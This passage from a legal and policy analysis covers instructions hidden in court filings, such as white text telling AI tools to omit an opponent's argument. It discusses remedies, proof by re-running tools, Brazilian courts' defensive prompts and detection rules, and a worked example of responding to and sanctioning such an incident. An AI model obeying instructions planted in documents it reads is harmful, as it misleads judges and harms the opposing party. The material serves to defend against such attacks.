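No court is publicly known to have decided what to do about a ruling influenced by a planted instruction. Ward notes that the courts at Parauapebas and in Connecticut both caught the text before it could affect the outcome. The closest parallels involve ordinary misuse of AI. PYMNTS mentions two American judges who acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, and a Canadian court has reportedly set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. The lack of cases is not strong evidence that no ruling has been affected, because a slanted summary normally stays in the judge's office, where the parties can't check it for errors as they can a published order.

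If somebody finds the instruction before the ruling, the judge can discard the tool's output and read the filings, or ask someone who has not seen the output to prepare a new summary. The same judge can usually continue, although irrelevant information does influence judges. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which a starting figure (anchoring) or the wording of a problem (framing) swayed their answers. It also mentions some evidence that judges can correct for a bias if they know about it and want to. Another judge should take over if the first has already expressed a firm view based on the corrupted summary.

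After the ruling, the judge could first reconsider the affected points without the tool and explain the result in writing. This is quick, but judges may be reluctant to conclude that a machine misled them. An appeal is more independent. An appeal court that considers a legal question afresh can correct the problem, provided it does not rely on the same summary. It is less able to correct findings of fact, because appeal courts often defer to the trial judge on those. If the injected instruction may have distorted a finding that decided the case, a rehearing is the safer remedy.

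A party whose argument is missing from a judgment may be able to challenge the judgment without mentioning AI. Article 489 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure treats a decision as lacking reasons if it ignores an argument that could in theory have undermined its conclusion. The party can ask the judge to address the argument, or appeal. This works well for the omitted deadline argument, but less well if the judge mentions the argument and dismisses it in a sentence because the summary made it look weak.

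Final judgments are harder to reopen. In US federal courts, a party normally has one year to seek relief for an opponent's fraud or misconduct. In Brazil, a party usually has two years to bring an action to annul a final judgment because of the winner's deceit. An audit of old filings could easily find an injected instruction after those deadlines. The US deadline does not apply to fraud on the court, but that exception usually requires the fraud to have succeeded.

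A planted instruction should not automatically undo a judgment. If the party who planted it lost anyway, the opponent has no complaint about the result, and a rehearing would give the wrongdoer a second chance. The court should grant fresh review to the party that the instruction was likely to harm, but it should first check where the text came from, since a losing party could add a hidden paragraph to its own copy of an exhibit and blame the winner.

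### The problem of proof

To show that an instruction influenced a ruling, a party would have to prove that a model read the filing, that the instruction changed the model's output and that the changed output affected the judge. Logs can settle the first point if the court kept them.

The second requires an experiment in which the court, or an expert it appoints, runs the tool on the filing many times with the instruction and many times without it. The CNJ recommends preserving the model version, standing instructions, settings, inputs and outputs, partly to make such an experiment possible. Ramos Neto and colleagues point out that Brazil has no rules on preserving this evidence, freezing the versions or letting the parties challenge the technical findings. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, nobody may be able to run the experiment.

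Suppose the judge's summary left out the deadline argument. In 100 new runs with the instruction, the argument is missing 30 times, and in 100 runs without it, 5 times. The instruction then appears to account for 25 of the 30 omissions. If it never prevents an omission that would otherwise have happened, the chance that it caused the one in the judge's summary is

(30 − 5) / 30 ≈ 83%

This would meet a court's "more likely than not" standard. If the argument had been missing 6 times with the instruction and 5 times without it, the same calculation would give only 17%, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

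Nobody can rerun a judge's decision with an accurate summary to see whether the outcome changes. Courts generally don't let parties question judges about how they reached a decision, and a judge might not know whether a missing argument would have mattered. The written reasons provide some evidence. If they follow the wording of a corrupted summary, the summary probably influenced the judge, while a detailed discussion of the argument it left out suggests that the judge found that argument elsewhere.

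American law has faced a similar problem in jury trials. In the criminal case *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court presumed that private contact with a juror about the case was harmful and required the government to show that it was not. Lower courts disagree about how strong that presumption still is. Judge Spader, in Connecticut, compared a planted instruction to a secret conversation with a juror, and the *Remmer* presumption fits that comparison, although a judge is better able than a juror to explain a decision in writing.

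A similar presumption would be reasonable here. If a re-run shows that an instruction probably altered a summary on a point that could have decided the case, and the judge received that summary, the opponent should get a fresh review without proving what the judge was thinking. The court holds nearly all the evidence, and the opponent did nothing wrong. Some reviews would confirm the original result, but the number of reviews should be manageable. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for the STJ, about 51 outputs a year would change out of more than half a million cases, and only some of those changes would concern a decisive point. If one firm had put the same effective instruction into thousands of petitions, the court could re-run the tool on all of them and first review the cases where the summary changed most.

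## What procedure should adjudicators follow?

The most detailed official guidance on handling a planted instruction comes from Brazil, where four bodies published advice between November 2025 and June 2026. All four expect a person to review an AI tool's output. They differ on what to do with the hidden text and on how soon a court should treat it as misconduct, and none sets out a full procedure from discovery to sanction.

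### What the guidance recommends

Six months before the Parauapebas judgment, the AI committee of Rondônia's state court (TJRO) required the court's AI systems to log every prompt and answer, and to be tested with known hidden-text techniques before launch (*Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário*, 2025). If a judge suspects manipulation, the committee recommends an expert examination where appropriate. Any sanction must respect the filer's right to be heard.

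The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG), which advises the state's judges, issued a note on hidden prompts dated 5 May 2026, a week before Parauapebas. The centre distinguishes negligence, such as citing precedents that a chatbot invented, from planting a hidden prompt, which it treats as inherently intentional. Judges who find a hidden prompt may fine the filer and inform the bar and the prosecutors. The centre reads the law as requiring a warning before a fine for an act against the dignity of justice, so it suggests that the judge first issue an order asking the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt.

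The federal appeals court for part of north-eastern Brazil (TRF5) wrote a protocol, which CIJAC reprints, in the form of a prompt that a judge or clerk pastes into a chatbot before giving it any case documents. The prompt's eleven rules require the model to treat only the user's own messages as instructions. The model must also screen the documents for signs of a planted instruction, grade each sign as high, medium or low, and put a warning above its answer. If the grade is high, it must withhold the draft until the user types a set confirmation.

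The CNJ concentrates on evidence. It recommends recording each incident in enough detail to reproduce what the tool did and certifying the discovery in the case file.

| | TJRO | CIJMG | TRF5 protocol | CNJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Conversion to plain text strips the metadata | Filters remove it | The model treats it as data and warns the user | Software sets it aside and keeps it |
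| AI work on the file | No specific rule | The tool reports the text, then shows its draft | Pauses after a high-grade sign | The court records how it contained the problem |
| Hearing the filer | Yes, with an expert if necessary | Yes, before one type of fine | No rule | Left to the judge |
| Sanction | Existing procedural sanctions | Fines, plus notice to the bar and prosecutors | Left to the user | Left to the judge |

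Software that strips out hidden text can destroy evidence that the CNJ wants courts to keep. Rondônia's conversion to plain text also discards the colour and size of the words, which courts need to spot hidden text at document intake. A court can follow both sets of advice if it saves the original, inspects the formatting and then converts a copy.

The Minas Gerais note contains a harder conflict. CIJMG offers judges a "defensive prompt" that instructs their AI tools to ignore commands in the case file and report any they find. That part is sensible. But the prompt also instructs the tool to write a separate chapter of the draft condemning the party, setting the fine at the legal maximum and sending letters to the bar and the prosecutors. The same centre advises judges to ask the party first, and never to let an AI tool weigh evidence or decide the merits. After a false alarm, the judge would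 receive a completed draft condemning a party who had done nothing wrong. Courts could keep the instructions to ignore and report commands and delete the rest.

A high-grade TRF5 warning is not evidence of intent, because the grade covers both commands to decide a case a certain way and invented precedents that could mislead the judge. CIJMG classifies invented precedents as negligence.

In July, the intelligence centre of Acre's courts (CIJAC) adopted the Minas Gerais note and the TRF5 protocol in full. CIJAC considers them complementary because one deals with how institutions respond and the other protects individual users whatever their platform's safeguards. It does not discuss where they conflict. A clerk who gave a chatbot the prompts from both would be asking it to withhold the draft and also to show a draft that includes the maximum fine.

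The protocol's main advantage is that it requires no work from the court's IT department, but it relies on the model to check its own input. That worked well for some models and badly for others in the tests of written warnings. TRF5 publishes no test results with the protocol, but acknowledges that it can raise false alarms and miss attacks. TRF5 also warns that hidden layers may go undetected if the chatbot's file reader drops them, and recommends a local test before routine use.

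### Before anyone files anything

A court first has to know which of its tools read filings. The CNJ wants Sinapses, its register of AI systems, to hold at least fifteen items about each tool, including whether the tool processes outside documents, uses OCR or sets suspect text aside, and how it performed in earlier tests.

A register of official tools will not include a clerk's personal chatbot account. TRF5 has begun to address this gap by asking a working group, in *Portaria Conjunta 2*, to propose how the court's inspectorate should monitor AI use by judges and staff. Other courts could start with a short form on which staff record every outside tool they use for case documents.

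None of the four bodies sets a filing standard for hidden text. The STJ does now require filers to enter a structured summary in a separate field of the filing system, so that AI can sort and group cases, according to Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), in *STJ regulamenta a exigência de apresentação de resumo estruturado*. This could help security, because a short typed summary is easier for a person to check than a long PDF. But one party writes the summary specifically for the sorting tool, so somebody still has to compare it with the petition. A standard for hidden text could require filers to provide a searchable text layer that matches the page and to remove comments and tracked changes from their pleadings.

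None of the four recommends asking filers to certify that a file contains no concealed instructions, either. Under the order that CIJMG suggests, one filer answers a similar question after suspicion has arisen, whereas a certification would require everyone to answer it beforehand, when an honest lawyer can still open the file and look. The certification should state only that the filer has hidden no text to influence software and knows of none. Someone who makes a PDF on a phone can truthfully sign that, but could not guarantee what the phone's software put in the file.

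The CNJ recommends training judges, staff and technicians, both before they start using a tool and while they use it, to recognise manipulated output and know where to report it. A lecture may not be enough. It would be better to give staff summaries of closed cases, some missing an argument, and measure how many omissions they catch.

The CNJ also wants repeated testing in proportion to each system's risk, while TJRO adds statistical sampling of ordinary outputs. Sampling can reveal common faults but will seldom catch a rare manipulation. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for the STJ, planted instructions would change about 51 of 508,666 outputs in a year. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them, and the checker might miss it. Courts therefore also need to test their systems with instructions they plant themselves.

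### When somebody finds the text

In this invented case, a tenant without a lawyer sues her landlord in a Brazilian court over a deposit of R$6,000. On Monday the landlord's lawyer files a twelve-page defence, and the court's AI tool summarises it. On Thursday a clerk copies a paragraph from page 9 and finds a line of white text with an instruction for AI systems to leave out the tenant's inspection report.

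The table lists seven steps the court could take. Official sources support several of them, but the other steps and the order are inferred.

| Step | Official support |
|---|---|
| Stop AI processing of the file | TRF5 protocol, for high-grade signs and only until the user confirms |
| Preserve the original | CNJ |
| Record the tool's version and logs | CNJ; TJRO requires logs of all use |
| Certify the finding in the case record | CNJ |
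| Notify both sides | CNJ, through the certificate |
| Hear the filer | CIJMG and TJRO |
| Decide whether earlier outputs need review | No explicit recommendation, though the CNJ's records make it possible |

The clerk **stops the AI work** by taking the defence out of the tool's queue, and marks Monday's summary so that nobody relies on it. The lawsuit continues, because the judge can read twelve pages without the tool. TRF5 would let the AI work resume once the user confirmed, but the user cannot tell whether the instruction is affecting the model's output. If the file had 5,000 pages, the court might have to resume the AI work anyway, and should then use a cleaned copy.

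To preserve the evidence, the clerk should save the file exactly as it arrived and compute its digital fingerprint. The CNJ suggests fingerprinting the relevant passages, but fingerprinting the whole file also helps the court show where the suspected injection was if someone later disputes it. The clerk should not paste the suspected injection into a chatbot to ask what it means.

The clerk should save the model version, instructions, settings, inputs and outputs needed to re-run the tool. The CNJ's list also includes the user who made the request and any filters or alerts it triggered. In May, a proposal to the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros had called for the institute to study minimum standards for preserving such digital evidence, and the CNJ's list covers much of what a standard would need. The clerk should save these records quickly because the supplier may replace the model within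 weeks. If a clerk used a personal account, the only record might be the conversation on the clerk's screen.

The clerk certifies the discovery by noting in the case record that page 9 of the defence contains white text addressed to AI systems, that a clerk found it on Thursday at 10.40, and that the court's tool had summarised the file on Monday. The CNJ limits the certificate to the fact of detection, so the clerk does not mention fraud or guess who typed the line. The CNJ's recommendation concerns text that an AI system detects, but the parties have the same need to know when a person finds it.

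The defensive prompt from CIJMG would have the AI tool report more, including the full hidden text and the tax numbers of the party and the lawyer. The tax numbers are irrelevant to a finding about page 9, and the full text belongs in a restricted annex that both sides can open.

**Notify.** The court sends both sides the certificate. The tenant's copy explains in plain language what the clerk found and which of her documents it concerned. If she asked a chatbot to help her answer the defence, the hidden line could have affected its advice. That is a good reason to tell her on Thursday instead of waiting until the judge has decided about a sanction.

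The judge gives the lawyer five working days to explain. If the judge asks only whether the petition contains a hidden prompt, as CIJMG suggests, a lawyer who has never looked may answer no in good faith and appear to have lied. So the judge shows him the hidden line, asks who prepared the file, and requests its earlier versions. The lawyer blames an old template, but the earlier versions show that the template was clean and that the line appeared an hour before filing. He then admits that he added it. If the versions had not settled the matter, the judge could have ordered the expert examination that Rondônia's court provides for.

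**Review.** Monday's summary did not mention the inspection report, so a clerk who has not seen that summary writes a new one. Because the judge has not ruled, the court has nothing to reopen in this case. The court also searches the lawyer's other filings and finds the same line in two of them, one in a pending case and the other in a case that a different judge decided last month. That judge now has to consider the remedies for an affected ruling.

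### Choosing the sanction

The CNJ leaves the sanction to the judge, and CIJMG urges rigour without saying how to choose an amount. The judge could reasonably start with intent, because without it there is at most carelessness to punish. CIJMG considers a hidden prompt inherently intentional, which is true of the person who wrote it but may not be true of the person who signed the filing.

If an old template really had carried the line into the defence, the lawyer's fault would have been not checking the file. The note describes a scheme that might suit such a lawyer. The Goiás bar's ethics tribunal lets lawyers who file false AI-generated information avoid disciplinary proceedings if they formally retract it and take a course. The scheme does not cover planted text, but a bar could extend it to lawyers who did not know the text was in the documents they signed.

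The landlord's lawyer used the line in three cases, which makes his position worse. But he made all three filings before the court confronted him, so they show a practice rather than defiance. Matthew Elliott, by contrast, hid more text in Connecticut after a judge had warned him.

Professional status affects the type of sanction more than its severity. The bar can discipline a lawyer, who has fewer excuses for misunderstanding the rules. For a litigant without a lawyer, a clear warning followed by a limit on electronic filing will often be enough. In Brazil, it is also unsettled whether a court may fine a lawyer.

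The effect of the instruction should matter mainly for compensation. The tenant could recover what it cost her to respond to the incident, and more if she had relied on a misleading summary of her own. If the attempt failed, she would recover less, but the conduct would still not be excused.

These factors explain little of the difference between the Brazilian fines so far. Much of it arises because the penalty depends on the value of the claim. The usual maximum of 20% of that value would be R$1,200 in the deposit case and R$168,500 at Parauapebas. A judge who considers R$1,200 too little for a lawyer who did this three times would have to rely on the bar to discipline the lawyer further.

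### Referral and shared records

CIJMG suggests informing both the bar and the prosecutors, but does not say when. Except in an emergency, it would be fairer to wait for the lawyer's answer and send it with the certificate. The decision should state plainly what remains unproved, because the judge's published wording may be all that the bar reads before it acts, as the Rondônia suspension shows (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026).

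Courts also need to tell one another about injection attempts. The CNJ refers courts to the judiciary's cybersecurity rules, which provide for a response team in each court and, where appropriate, a report to a national centre. The rules apply to cyber incidents and to events that suggest a system's integrity or safe operation has suffered. They might not cover a hidden instruction that no tool followed, and nearly all known attempts are of that kind.

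Most of the available figures come from the press. Nobody has published a common definition, so the totals that Bonin and RedeTV! reported may count different things. A useful shared record would give the method of concealment, how the court found the text, which tool read it and whether the output changed. It would also include false alarms, because courts need them to work out how far to trust a flag. It could leave out the lawyer's name and the wording of the instruction.

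Sharing findings would help the labour courts soonest, since they all use Galileu. A line that one court finds in a template could also appear in hundreds of petitions in other courts.

### What the procedure costs

False accusations are the most serious harm, and the order of the steps affects how many a court makes. In the earlier example of 100,000 files, the software wrongly flagged 1,998. If the court ordered every flagged filer to explain, and each answer took an hour, people who had done nothing wrong would spend about 50 working weeks answering. If a clerk first opened each flagged file, which would take about 105 hours, the court would have to question only the filers whose hidden text had no obvious innocent cause. The TRF5 protocol could also produce false alarms, though with less serious effects. Petitions are full of demands, so staff might see warnings so often that they start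 typing the confirmation without reading.

People without lawyers would bear more of the burden than firms, because they may not understand a notice about a text layer and are less likely to have earlier versions of a file. A court can reduce the burden by showing them a picture of the page with the hidden words marked, and by accepting a simple explanation when the words are harmless.

Filing standards can exclude people with disabilities if the court drafts them carelessly. A rule requiring flat page images would stop hidden text, but blind judges, lawyers and litigants who use screen readers could not read the filings. The standard should therefore require readable text and expressly allow image descriptions. Courts should take the same care with sanctions. An order to file on paper, like the one in Connecticut, is mild for most people but could prevent a litigant who cannot travel to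 the courthouse from filing, unless the court accepts documents by post.

The judge can keep the delay short by handling the misconduct separately from the dispute. In the deposit case, the judge can read the defence on Thursday and hold the hearing on the planned date, while the lawyer's five days are still running. An urgent request, such as one for medical treatment, should never wait for an inquiry into who typed the white text. An expert examination takes longer and costs money, so it makes sense only when the filer disputes the facts and the sanction depends on them.

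How much to publish is harder to judge. The public CIJMG note prints two sample commands and lists ways of hiding them, and the TRF5 protocol, also public, lists the phrases that its screening looks for. Staff need examples to recognise an attack, but courts could have put them in training material instead. Saying nothing would not work either, since the press had covered the subject widely by June and the parties have a right to know what happened in their case. Courts can reasonably publish that they found hidden text, where it was and what they did about it, without revealing the wording.

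A small court cannot do all of this at once, and the CNJ plans to develop the more complex measures through a cybersecurity programme run with the United Nations Development Programme. But a court needs no new software to save the original file, record which tool read it and tell both sides. If it skips these steps, it may be unable to reconstruct the incident later.
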